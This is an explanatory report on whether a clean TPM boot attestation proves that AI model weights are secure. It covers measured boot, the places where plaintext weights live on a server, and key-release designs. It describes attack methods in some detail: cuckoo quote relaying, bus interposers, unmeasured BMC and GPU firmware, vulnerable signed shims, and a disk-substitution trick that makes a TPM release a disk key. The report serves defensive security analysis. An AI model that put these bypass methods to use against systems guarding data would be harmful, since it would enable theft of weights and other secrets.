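# Does a clean boot attestation show that model weights are secure on a server?

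## What a boot attestation reports and where model weights sit on a server

In remote attestation, one computer gives another evidence of the software it has started. On many servers the evidence comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores cryptographic records of the boot process and signs statements about them. Attestation is particularly useful to companies that run large AI models, because their servers hold model weights, the learned numbers of a model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. When a server passes the check, its operator may conclude that the weights on it are secure.

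A boot attestation describes how a server started, but the security of the weights depends on who can read the memory and storage that hold them while the server runs, perhaps months later. Whether a clean attestation is evidence that the weights are secure therefore depends on what it covers and where the weights sit.

### Measured boot

When a server powers on, its processor runs firmware, low-level software stored on a chip on the motherboard. The firmware loads a bootloader, a small program that finds the operating system. The bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware and starts everything else.

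In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one before handing over to it. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data, 32 bytes for the common SHA-256 function, and changing any bit of the input produces an unrelated fingerprint. A measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration, recorded before it runs. The *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile* from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, requires code to measure whatever it is about to give control to. The order matters because a malicious kernel that ran before being measured could report any hash. When the previous stage measures the kernel first, its true hash is already in the TPM by the time it runs.

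The TPM keeps measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), of which a chip has between eight and twenty-four. Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register, an operation that works as follows:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can take a measurement back out, because H is one-way. Only restarting the machine clears the boot registers. The firmware and bootloader also write an event log in ordinary memory that lists each measurement and describes what was measured.

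A toy version shows how a change affects the chain. In it, hashes are three-digit numbers and the register starts at 0. Each extend operation multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits.

| Log entry | Measurement, clean boot | Register afterwards | Measurement, altered kernel | Register afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
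| Kernel | 905 | 677 | 530 | 302 |
| Kernel command line | 268 | 255 | 268 | 630 |

The command line is identical in both boots, but the final value changes from 255 to 630 because the last step used the altered register as its input. Order also matters, since measuring the command line before the kernel in the clean boot would give 145. In this toy example, an intruder could work out that extending 302 with a made-up measurement of 893 gives 255 again. A real TPM doesn't have this weakness, because there is no known way to find such a number for SHA-256.

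A real server spreads its measurements over several registers (PCRs). The Trusted Computing Group's profile assigns PCRs 0 to 7 to everything before the operating system and 8 to 15 to the operating system itself. PCR 0 covers the core firmware, PCR 2 the drivers for add-in cards, and PCR 4 the bootloader. If the bootloader is GRUB, as is usual on Linux, PCR 8 records its commands and the options it passes to the kernel, according to *Other Trusted Boot chains*, documentation from the open-source firmware project TianoCore.

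Two parts of this chain rest on trust alone. No earlier code can measure the first code that runs, so a checker has to assume it is sound. The TPM also hashes whatever it receives. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the security guide of an open-source attestation system, warns that nothing in the chip's operation makes the log entries true, so the firmware and bootloader have to record them accurately.

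Measured boot also doesn't block any software. An altered kernel still runs, but measured boot records a different hash for it. Secure boot is the firmware feature that blocks unauthorised software, by launching a bootloader only if an authorised vendor has signed it. A server can use both, and PCR 7 records the secure boot settings. If an attacker installs an old bootloader with a known flaw, secure boot lets it run because the vendor's signature is still valid, and vendors find it hard to revoke the signing key without leaving many machines unable to start. Measured boot also lets the old bootloader run, but records its hash, which a remote checker can compare with a list of current versions. Keylime recommends that comparison over relying on secure boot.

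### The quote and the party that checks it

To learn what a node has booted, a remote service sends it a nonce, a random number used once. The TPM packages its PCR values with the nonce and signs the package, producing a quote. The private half of the signing key, called the attestation key, never leaves the TPM, so the node's operating system cannot produce the signature itself. The operating system also cannot get the TPM to sign a forged quote. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) restricts attestation keys to signing digests that the TPM has created, and every genuine TPM statement begins with a fixed header value. When the TPM hashes data from outside, it checks for that header and, if the header is present, does not allow the attestation key to sign the digest.

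*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes step by step what the remote service does next. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and covers routers and switches, but a server's TPM works in the same way. The service checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a replay of an old quote. It repeats the extend calculation over the event log and compares the result with the signed PCR values. A mismatch means that someone may have tampered with the log. The service then compares the log entries with reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software. A quote that took too long to arrive also fails.

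The service must also know which machine produced the quote, because a compromised node might pass the nonce to a healthy machine and return that machine's quote as its own. Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this by having the manufacturer issue certificates that tie the attestation key to a device's serial number.

Fedorkow and colleagues require software suppliers to provide signed reference values, but most manufacturers do not, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 post by a security practitioner who has deployed measured boot at scale. No public database of known-good PCR values exists either. Part of the difficulty is the number of valid combinations. A fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial disk images has 72 on a single hardware model and 360 on five models. Some start-up steps also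 run in a varying order, which changes the final value even when the software is identical. Large verification services therefore check individual log entries against a policy instead of matching whole PCR values. Operators build their own reference values by recording machines they believe to be good, so a "clean" result means that the node matches a list its own operator drew up.

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the usual names for the parties. The attester is the node that produces the evidence. The verifier is the service that compares the evidence with reference values and returns a verdict. The relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by admitting the node to a network. One machine may fill two of these roles. One of the document's use cases is protecting a machine-learning model. The relying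 party holds the model, or a key that decrypts it, and releases the model or key to a device that passes attestation.

A clean boot attestation here means a valid, fresh quote whose boot measurements all match approved values. The quote is fresh in the sense that its nonce proves the TPM signed it after the verifier asked. The nonce doesn't show when the measurements were taken, and Birkholz and colleagues note that they may be much older than the signature. If a node booted in March and the verifier asks in June, the June signature covers measurements from March. Fedorkow and colleagues accordingly describe the goal of attestation as assurance that software and configuration were authentic and unmodified "when the device started".

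### Where the weights are

Model weights can stay encrypted while nobody is running the model. Producing an output consists largely of multiplying the weights by other numbers, and the processor normally needs the decrypted values to do so. Homomorphic encryption, the known alternative, computes on data without decrypting it, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes it as not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require. The weights therefore have to become plaintext somewhere on the node, and on an ordinary server they do so in several places.

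| Place | Form of the weights | Why a copy is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File in local or network storage | Encrypted, if the operator encrypts it | The node loads the model from it |
| Page cache | Plaintext or encrypted, depending on which layer decrypts | The kernel keeps file contents it has read |
| Process memory | Plaintext | The serving program prepares the weights for the GPUs |
| Transfer buffers | Plaintext | The GPU driver stages data for copying |
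| GPU memory | Plaintext | The GPUs compute with the weights |
| Links between GPUs and between nodes | Plaintext, unless the link encrypts | Large models span many GPUs |
| Checkpoints | Plaintext, unless the job or the storage encrypts them | Training jobs save their progress |
| Crash dumps | Plaintext, often partial | The system saves memory after a failure |

The page cache is the part of main memory where the operating system keeps recently used file contents. When a program reads a file, the kernel normally copies the contents from disk into the cache and serves the program from there, so that the next read is fast. Whether the cached copy is plaintext depends on where decryption happens. With disk encryption, the kernel decrypts each block before placing it in the cache, so the cache holds plaintext. This protects the file if someone steals the disk, but not from a program on the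 running node that has permission to open it. If the serving program does its own decryption, the cache holds only ciphertext, and the plaintext first appears in the program's memory. But if the program writes a decrypted temporary file, the plaintext enters the cache. This happens even with a memory-backed file system, because Linux keeps those files in the page cache too.

The kernel generally keeps the cached file until it needs the memory for something else, even if the serving program has moved the weights to the GPUs and then freed its own copy or exited. On a machine with spare memory, a complete plaintext copy can stay there indefinitely with no program using it. Many loaders map the file instead of making a separate copy in process memory, so the program's address space points directly to the cached pages.

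The weights then move from main memory to the GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic. The driver usually stages them in buffers that the kernel has locked in place, so that the GPU can fetch the data directly. These buffers are much smaller than the model, but every weight may pass through them during loading. The weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic single out memory dumps and performance counters, hardware features meant for debugging and measurement, as risks at this point.

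The weights of the largest models rarely fit on one GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated that the largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. When a model is answering requests, the links between GPUs mostly carry intermediate results, but many training jobs split the weights and repeatedly exchange the pieces over those links. Weights also cross the links when one node loads a model from another. The white paper mentions two common link technologies, NVLink and InfiniBand, but leaves their security out of its scope.

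Unlike the other copies of the weights, checkpoints and crash dumps survive a reboot. A training job saves its weights at intervals so that a failure does not lose weeks of work, and each of those files is a usable model. Backups raise the same problem, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can expose the weights however well the serving system protects them. When a program fails, the operating system may write its memory to a crash dump for engineers to study, and a kernel failure can trigger a dump of all main memory. How much of the model ends up in the file depends on settings that an administrator may have chosen to save disk space.

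All of this describes an ordinary server. Trusted execution environments are hardware-isolated areas whose memory other software cannot read. They change who can reach some of these copies, but the code inside them still works on plaintext.

None of these places appears in a boot measurement. The boot registers hold hashes of code and configuration, and the node normally records the last of them before it loads any weights. Linux can continue measuring after boot with a component that hashes files as programs open them and extends PCR 10. But an entry for the weight file would only identify what a program opened, and according to Keylime, such a log does not guarantee even the file's current state. The entry would not list the copies in the page cache or GPU memory, or the programs able to read them. Suppose two nodes boot the same software in the same order. One sits idle while the other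 serves a model, and an intruder who broke in after boot is copying the weights out of the second node's GPU memory. PCRs 0 to 9 hold the same values on both nodes, and both pass the verifier's check of their boot measurements.

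## The argument from a clean boot to secure weights, premise by premise

An operator may take a clean boot attestation from a node as proof that the model weights are secure, meaning that no attacker can copy them out of that node. This inference depends on six premises, which usually go unstated.

| Premise | What has to be true | How weights could leak if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1, origin | The evidence is genuine, fresh and from this node | A compromised node passes on another machine's quote |
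| P2, coverage | The measurements include all code and firmware that can reach the weights | Altered GPU firmware copies the GPU's memory |
| P3, soundness | The measured software has no exploitable flaw | A crafted request gives an attacker control of the serving program |
| P4, persistence | What runs now is what the node measured | Someone installs a program after boot that reads the page cache |
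| P5, authorised use | Permitted software and people cannot be used to copy the weights out | An employee copies the weight file with an approved backup tool |
| P6, isolation | Nothing outside the measured software can read the memory | A device on the memory bus records the weights as they pass |

P1 and P2 establish that every component whose code could access the weights started with approved code. P3 and P4 add that the node still runs that code and that nobody has subverted it. P5 and P6 exclude attacks that leave the approved code unchanged, where the attacker misuses that code or reads the memory from outside. P2 and P6 overlap, because unmeasured firmware with access to memory breaks both. This report therefore uses P2 for code that runs on the node's own components and P6 for everything else, such as a probe on the memory bus or the host software underneath a virtual machine.

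If all six premises hold, the conclusion follows for the copies on that node, though a backup on another server needs its own argument. But the probability that all six hold can't be higher than that of the least likely one, and a boot quote is evidence for only the first two. Its signature and nonce are direct evidence for P1. The event log helps a little with P2 because it lists what the node measured, but the verifier has to know from elsewhere what is missing from the list. Operators have to support P3 and P4 by patching and monitoring running nodes, P5 by limiting what can leave the network, and P6 mostly with hardware that encrypts memory.

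### A hash identifies code without vouching for it

Matching SHA-256 hashes show only that two files are, for practical purposes, the same. If somebody discovers next year that an approved kernel has a flaw that lets any program read all of memory, the kernel's hash will not change. Whoever put that hash on the approved list judged the kernel to be good, and the TPM shows only that the node started it. A hash also doesn't limit what a program does with data. A backup tool has the same hash whether it is copying log files or model weights.

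Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, set out these limits as a list. SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host machine cannot read. The processor measures the starting contents of the virtual machine and signs a report, so the evidence is of the same kind as a TPM quote. According to the list, a valid report proves that:

- genuine AMD hardware running SEV-SNP produced it;
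- the hardware has specific firmware and microcode versions (microcode is low-level code inside the processor);
- the virtual machine started from a specific set of bytes;
- the virtual machine supplied specific data when it asked for the report, such as a nonce;
- a specific party authorised the launch, if the owner used an optional signed statement for this.

The points that attestation does not prove correspond closely to the remaining premises.

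| Not proved by attestation | Premise that needs it |
| --- | --- |
| The code is correct or secure | P3 |
| The code does what its vendor claims | P3 and P5 |
| Nobody has compromised the virtual machine since launch | P4 |
| The host's software behaves correctly outside the protected area | P6 |
| No information leaks through side channels, such as timing | P6 |

Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". If an image contains a backdoor, the hardware still reports the image's hash accurately, and the verifier must already know that the hash belongs to a bad image. Reviewing the source code helps only if the reviewer can connect it to the hash, which requires a build that is reproducible to the byte. Asad and colleagues point out that a single timestamp inside a binary changes the measurement.

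*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to show a verifier what properties a hashed file has. Its example is a proprietary script on a Linux server whose kernel hashes files as programs open them. Normally the vendor would publish the script's hash and the verifier would look for it. Here the vendor instead supplies a certificate, backed by a trusted execution environment (TEE), stating that the script with this hash has certain properties. The TPM's quote still proves only which script the server opened. The certificate can support P3 or P5, but only for properties that someone chose to check.

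### P1: whether the quote comes from this node

The signature shows that a genuine TPM made the quote, and the nonce shows that the quote is recent. It is harder to show that the TPM sits in this particular node. The PCR values can't show this, because TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* rules out recording serial numbers or anything else that could identify an individual machine. A quote from any healthy server of the same model therefore contains the right values. The TPM's certificate can't show it either, because it authenticates the chip but contains nothing about the computer around it. According to Keylime, the industry group behind the standard chose this design deliberately. The TPM 2.0 specification tells users to link the chip to the platform before they trust a quote, but includes no built-in way to do so.

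Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, worked out how an attacker can exploit this gap. Malware on the target relays the verifier's nonce to a healthy machine that the attacker owns, and returns that machine's quote. Parno called this a cuckoo attack and wrote the user's reasoning as rules of logic to find the faulty one:

- A TPM is trustworthy if the computer it sits in is physically secure, and untrustworthy if it is not.
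- A computer is trustworthy if its TPM is, and untrustworthy if its TPM is not.
- If a computer reports that it contains a certain TPM, then it does.

Now suppose malware on Alice's physically secure computer reports that the computer contains the attacker's TPM. The third rule implies that the report is true. The TPM is then trustworthy by the first rule, and Alice's computer is trustworthy by the second. But the TPM is actually in the attacker's machine, which is not physically secure, so the TPM and Alice's computer are also untrustworthy. Parno resolves the contradiction by replacing the third rule with one under which a user may conclude that a TPM is in a computer only if a trusted person vouches for it or the user has a direct hardware connection to the chip.

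Two simpler defences fail. One is to cut the target's network connection while the verifier requests an attestation. An attacker who physically holds a TPM can extract its private key in advance and give it to the malware, which then needs no connection. The other is to set a time limit on the response. The TPMs that Parno considered took half a second or more to sign, and their speed varied enough to hide the delay from a relay.

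An operator with its own servers can do the vouching by recording each TPM's key when the server arrives and keeping an inventory of which key belongs to which machine, or by relying on the manufacturer's certificates. But somebody has to set this up. By default, Keylime's agent, the program that collects evidence on the node, registers the TPM's keys under a random or user-supplied identifier. Keylime does not check by default that the identifier belongs to that machine.

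Even the right TPM can hold the wrong measurements. In many data-centre servers, the TPM is a separate chip that receives measurements over a bus. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) describes what an attacker with physical access to that bus can do. The attacker can replace the true hash of a malicious kernel with the approved hash, or divert the true measurements to a second TPM, possibly one emulated in software, while sending approved values to the real one. The firmware gets a normal reply to every command, and the real TPM later signs a clean quote. Some motherboards already have programmable chips on this bus, so an attacker who gains remote access to one might not need to touch the server. In the proposed fix, a security component inside the processor package records the early firmware and the public key of the TPM that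 received the measurements, so that the verifier can check the pairing. The May 2026 text is a draft for public comment and carries a notice not to design products from it yet.

On a rented virtual machine, P1 is weaker still. The TPM there is usually software that the cloud provider runs as part of the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines. Keylime warns that nobody certifies virtual TPMs and that most of them no longer have a chain of trust back to hardware. The customer typically has only the provider's assurance that the virtual TPM works as specified. A customer who accepts that assurance still has to get the virtual TPM's key from the provider, because otherwise an attacker could substitute quotes from a malicious virtual TPM. In effect, the customer has to trust the provider's entire infrastructure.

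Confidential virtual machines let a verifier rely on the processor's signature instead of the provider's word, but they are also vulnerable to relay attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the signature certifies the code and the processor but not where the processor is. An operator could secretly run the workload on a machine in its own possession and attack the hardware. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from Intel processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. *Proof of Cloud* ties the processor's report to a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, so that both have to come from the same physical machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses two TEEs that derive the same key only if they are on the same machine. One TEE encrypts the verifier's nonce with its key, and the other can decrypt it only if nobody has relayed the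 request to another machine.

Defences against relaying don't help if an attacker can forge the signature. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their signing keys. Asad and colleagues explain that an attacker with that secret can forge a report for any firmware version on an affected processor, including one that verifiers consider safe. A patch has closed the attack's original entry point.

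The error can also be in the verifier. Corgea's *Go-Attestation*, a vulnerability database entry, describes a 2026 flaw in a software library for checking event logs. When the library read a list of trusted hashes from the log, it failed to skip a header field that an attacker could control, and added those bytes to its own list of trusted hashes. An attacker could therefore put the hash of malicious software in that field and have the verifier accept the software as approved.

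An operator that records its own TPM keys, guards its buildings and patches its verifier has good reason to believe P1.

### P2: whether the measurements cover everything that matters

A verifier that replays the event log can detect edits to the log, but it can't detect a component that was never measured, because that component appears in neither the log nor the register. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) examined how measurement works in practice on Linux. They tested systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, in each version from 245 to 258. For each version, they booted a virtual machine 1,000 times and recorded every command between the machine and a software TPM.

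The logs were accurate, since they matched the recordings. But what the systems measured varied widely between versions and configurations. In one Fedora 43 setup, the researchers expected a measurement of the kernel command line because of the documentation, but it never appeared. The same system measured its disk-encryption key only after they switched that feature on. Some measurements went into separate files, so a verifier that collects only the main log couldn't explain the register values. Lacko and Švenda add that their tool can't find a component that the system never measured.

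A gap in coverage can even let an attacker choose the result. Google's *CVE-2021-42299* describes a case on the Surface Pro 3, a Microsoft tablet. A TPM can keep a separate set of PCRs for each hash function, and the tablet's firmware extended the SHA-1 set but left the SHA-256 set blank. An attacker could boot any operating system, extend the blank registers with the measurements of an approved one, and have the TPM sign the result. The attacker didn't need to break SHA-256, because repeating the approved sequence from the start produced the approved values. A 2026 report on Openwall, which hosts security mailing lists, describes a related flaw involving the partition table, which records how a disk is divided. The firmware could measure one copy of the table while later software used another, so the verifier received the expected layout even though the machine was using the attacker's.

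These faults are in code that was supposed to take measurements. An AI server also contains several processors whose firmware the host's boot process may not measure at all.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to update firmware and restart the server remotely, even when the server is off. In Keylime's example deployment, the BMC loads the firmware that makes the first measurements, so the whole chain depends on it. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* notes that a BMC may have its own TPM with its own set of PCRs, in which case the host's quote doesn't cover the BMC and the verifier has to request another. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working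 exploits. The researchers warn that a compromised BMC can give an attacker persistent, stealthy access to an entire fleet. Intel's Management Engine, another processor with its own firmware, raises a similar problem. The standard firmware code leaves measuring it to a platform-specific module, so whether it is measured depends on the manufacturer.

GPUs and network cards also run their own firmware. PCR 2 covers the driver that an add-in card supplies for the boot process, not the firmware running on the card. TianoCore explains that the host can request and record a hash of the card's firmware if the card supports SPDM, a protocol for exchanging such measurements. The example code it points to is a prototype. This gap matters because the GPUs hold the weights in plaintext.

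NVIDIA's GPUs with confidential computing provide separate evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the GPU derives a signing key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. The GPU uses this key to sign a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. In the setup that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the relying party checks both a quote for the virtual machine and a report from the GPU. A verifier that has only the host's boot quote lacks this evidence about the GPU. The security company Eclypsium and NVIDIA have also demonstrated an attack on the infrastructure beneath a model. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, reports that such a compromise could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls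 detecting it. The demonstration concerned tampering with a model, but theft could go undetected in the same way.

The program that serves the model may be missing from the boot measurements too. Many operators start it after boot in a container, a package holding a program and the files it needs. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of a confidential virtual machine the launch measurement misses. The measurement usually covers only the virtual firmware or, with a further option, the kernel, the initial disk image and the kernel command line as well. Containers, firewall rules and many other security settings come later. In Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, an automatic rule can insert a container that the workload's owner never requested. The verifier may therefore approve the node without any evidence about the program that handles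 the plaintext weights. Operators can narrow this gap by including a hash of the whole file system in the measured boot, so that the kernel can check each block as it reads it.

The node measures its bootloader, but if an old signed bootloader has a flaw that lets an attacker run code, the attacker controls every later measurement. The attacker's code can then start a malicious kernel and extend the PCR with the hash of the approved one. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* identified 11 old versions of shim, a small program that starts other bootloaders under secure boot. Any machine that trusted a particular Microsoft certificate from 2011 would run them. ESET reported them in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June. CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025) describes two signed firmware tools with a similar effect,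 both of which let an attacker overwrite the structure that the firmware uses for its secure boot checks.

Comparing hashes with a list of current versions catches these programs only if the list is up to date. An operator that built its list by recording the hashes from its own machines may have approved a vulnerable version.

A boot quote from the host therefore doesn't satisfy P2 on an ordinary server. An operator can come much closer to satisfying it by collecting separate evidence from the BMC, the GPUs and the network cards, and by measuring the serving program.

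### How far a clean quote should change the estimate of risk

A quote that doesn't prove security can still be evidence for it, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose attackers have tampered with 1% of 100,000 nodes at boot and compromised another 1% after boot, and the other 98% are sound. Suppose also that 5% of the nodes with boot tampering still produce a clean quote, because of a relayed quote, an unmeasured component or some other failure of P1 or P2. Every node without boot tampering produces a clean quote, including those that attackers compromised after boot.

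| State of the node | Nodes | Nodes with a clean quote | Share of all clean quotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampered with at boot | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05% |
| Compromised after boot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.01% |
| Sound | 98,000 | 98,000 | 98.94% |
| Total | 100,000 | 99,050 | 100% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(tampered at boot | clean quote) = (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.05%

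A clean quote reduces the risk of boot tampering from 1% to about 0.05%. The risk of compromise after boot stays at about 1%, rising very slightly because the nodes that failed are no longer counted. A clean quote is therefore strong evidence against boot tampering, but it only about halves the total risk to the weights, from 2% to about 1.06%.

Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter most:

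| Tampered at boot | Compromised after boot | Boot tampering that the quote misses | Total risk after a clean quote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 1.06% |
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 1.01% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 1.51% |
| 1.9% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 5% | 1.91% |

A boot check that missed nothing would lower the total only from 1.06% to 1.01%. The mix of attacks matters far more. A clean quote removes about nine tenths of the risk if nearly all attackers tamper with the boot process, but only about a twentieth if nearly all break in later. The mix also depends on the defence, because an attacker who knows that a verifier checks every boot has a reason to break in afterwards.

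A failed quote can be much stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose 1% of the nodes without boot tampering also fail, perhaps because the operator updated their software and forgot to update the approved list. That gives 990 false alarms alongside 950 real cases, so a node that fails has about a 49% chance of boot tampering, up from 1%.

### The case for relying on the quote

The calculation counts all compromised nodes equally, which understates what boot attestation contributes. A bootkit, which is malware that starts before the operating system, can control the kernel and therefore the information that security programs on the same machine receive. ESET names BlackLotus, Bootkitty and HybridPetya as bootkits that attackers could deploy through the vulnerable shims. Unmitigated Risk argues that no operating system can establish for itself whether the machine booted the intended software.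 An outside verifier can establish this from a signed quote, within the limits of P1 and P2.

Boot attestation also makes restarts more useful. If an intruder who broke in after boot has changed nothing on disk, a restart removes the intrusion. To survive the restart, the intruder has to alter something that the node will load again. If that is the bootloader or the kernel, the next quote fails verification, which pushes the intruder towards places that the measurements don't cover.

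Other defences depend on the boot check too. A verifier can search Linux's log of opened files for unauthorised software, but the kernel writes that log, so Keylime relies on it only after the boot attestation has shown that the kernel is approved. Access controls and monitoring software on the node depend on the kernel in the same way. If an attacker replaced the kernel at boot, a report from any of these defences would be weak evidence that the weights are safe.

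## Releasing the decryption key only to a node that attests

A tampered node can fail attestation and still load the weights. Operators can prevent this with key release, in which they store the weights encrypted and give a node the decryption key only if its attestation passes. With local sealing, the node's own TPM protects the key and checks the PCRs before returning it. With brokered release, a remote service holds the key and requires a quote before sending it.

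### Local sealing

To seal a key, a TPM encrypts it together with a policy, usually a list of PCR values. Only the same TPM can decrypt the result, and only while its PCRs match the policy. Planas (2025), in *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption*, describes how openSUSE, a Linux distribution, uses sealing to unlock an encrypted disk without a password. The process runs roughly as follows:

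1. The setup program creates a secret that unlocks the disk and predicts the PCR values that an approved boot will produce.
2. The TPM seals the secret to those values, and the setup program stores the sealed copy on the disk.
3. At the next boot, each stage measures the next one into the PCRs.
4. The initial disk image, a small temporary file system that prepares the real one, passes the sealed secret to the TPM.
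5. The TPM compares its PCRs with the policy. If they match, it returns the secret and the node opens the disk. If they don't, somebody has to type a recovery password.

In the toy example of measured boot, the approved software left the register at 255 and the altered kernel left it at 630. A key sealed to 255 stays sealed on the machine with the altered kernel.

No verifier takes part in this and the TPM produces no quote, so nobody outside the node learns of the release or can refuse it. Updates are also awkward because a new kernel changes the PCR values. openSUSE's tool predicts the new values and rewrites the TPM's policy before the restart, but an intruder with full control of a running node could presumably use the same mechanism to approve a malicious kernel for the next boot.

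The TPM also has to pass the secret to software, and the secret may travel over a bus on the motherboard. Planas mentions an attack on BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, that recovered the secret by reading the traffic on that bus. The Linux tools that openSUSE uses encrypt this traffic.

### A clean boot that gave an attacker the key

In January 2025, a developer who writes as oddlama showed that a TPM can release a disk key to an attacker even when the PCRs are clean. *Bypassing disk encryption on systems with automatic TPM2 unlock* (2025) demonstrates the attack on a Fedora system and a NixOS system, which used different unlocking tools. With some preparation, ten minutes of physical access is enough.

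The weakness is in how the initial disk image finds the main disk. It looks for an identifier that anyone can read from the disk, and it doesn't check whether the disk is the original. Planas sets out what an attacker can do with this:

1. The attacker leaves the approved boot software in place but substitutes another encrypted disk with the same identifier. This disk contains the attacker's own operating system.
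2. The machine boots the approved firmware, kernel and initial disk image, so the PCRs reach their approved values.
3. The TPM unseals the real key, which fails to open the substitute disk. The machine then prompts for a password, and the attacker types the one for the substitute.
4. The boot continues from the attacker's file system. A program there passes the original sealed secret to the TPM. The PCRs still match, so the TPM returns the secret, and the attacker can decrypt the original disk.

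Nobody altered a measured component, so the toy register would stay at 255. This is a failure of P2 (coverage) because the machine had not measured which root file system it opened, and the root file system supplies nearly every program that runs after the kernel. A remote verifier that checked the same PCRs would also have approved the machine.

The attack on a physical machine requires physical access, but on a rented virtual machine the host controls the storage and can make the substitution remotely. Red Hat's *confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes an attacker who replaces the root volume of a confidential virtual machine with a specially built operating system, which then has the same access to the virtual TPM as the genuine one.

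A PIN in the TPM's policy stops the attack, because the attacker's program can't supply it. But somebody has to enter the PIN at every boot, which is impractical in a data centre with thousands of servers. Another fix is to change a PCR as soon as a disk opens, so that the policy no longer matches and the TPM rejects any later request. Windows already does this. The security company Neodyme explains that the Microsoft bootloader uses PCR 11 to lock the disk key before it starts the operating system. On Linux, the equivalent is to extend PCR 15 with a value derived from the opened disk's key.

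openSUSE's developers didn't want to lock the key completely, because their update tool needs to unseal another secret later. Their initial disk image instead compares PCR 15 with a predicted value and halts the boot if the two differ. Even this took some care, because three encrypted disks that open in any order can produce six valid values of PCR 15, and openSUSE had to fix the order.

These protections work only if someone turns them on. A Fedora security ticket, *Full disk encryption bypass on systems using TPM*, notes that PCR 15 records nothing by default and that the setup tool does not warn users who include it in a policy. An administrator could easily believe that such a policy checks the disk.

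The disk header, which specifies how a disk is encrypted, can also be a weak point. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reports that the standard Linux tool accepted a header specifying a "null" cipher, which ignores its key and returns the data unchanged. If a malicious host supplied that header, a training job could save its checkpoints in plaintext to a disk that was supposed to be encrypted. The remedy is to authenticate or measure the header before using the disk.

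### Brokered release

In brokered release, the key is not on the node at all until a remote service sends it:

1. The operator encrypts the weights and gives the broker the key, with a policy that lists acceptable measurements.
2. The node boots and generates a new key pair. It keeps the private key to itself.
3. The broker sends a nonce.
4. The TPM signs a quote that covers the PCR values, the nonce and the node's public key.
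5. The verifier appraises the quote.
6. If the quote passes, the broker encrypts the weight key to the node's public key and sends the result.
7. The node recovers the weight key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

In September 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, introduced a service of this kind for its virtual servers (AWS, 2025). Its key management service acts as both verifier and broker. Customers write the expected PCR values into the policy for each key, and the service allows a request only if the server's signed attestation document contains the same values. AWS advises using PCRs 4 and 12 for a standard boot, or PCR 7 with secure boot. Its example policy requires the server to have a particular role in the customer's account as well as matching PCR values.

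The strength of a key-release policy depends on which PCRs it checks. A policy that checks only PCR 7 has the same weakness as secure boot, in that it may accept an old bootloader whose signature is still valid. AWS lets customers build server images with a measurement that represents all of the image's contents. A measurement that broad would cover the root file system that the disk-unlock attack replaced.

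The owner of a model can also act as the broker. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this for safety tests on confidential models. A program inside a TEE generates a key pair and publishes an attestation that contains the public key. The owner verifies the attestation and encrypts the model with that key. After processing the model, the program shuts down its TEE, so the plaintext exists there only during one job.

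### Why the evidence has to include the public key

If a node sent its quote and its public key separately, malware could relay a healthy node's quote, as in a cuckoo attack, and attach its own public key. The broker would then encrypt the weight key to the malware's public key.

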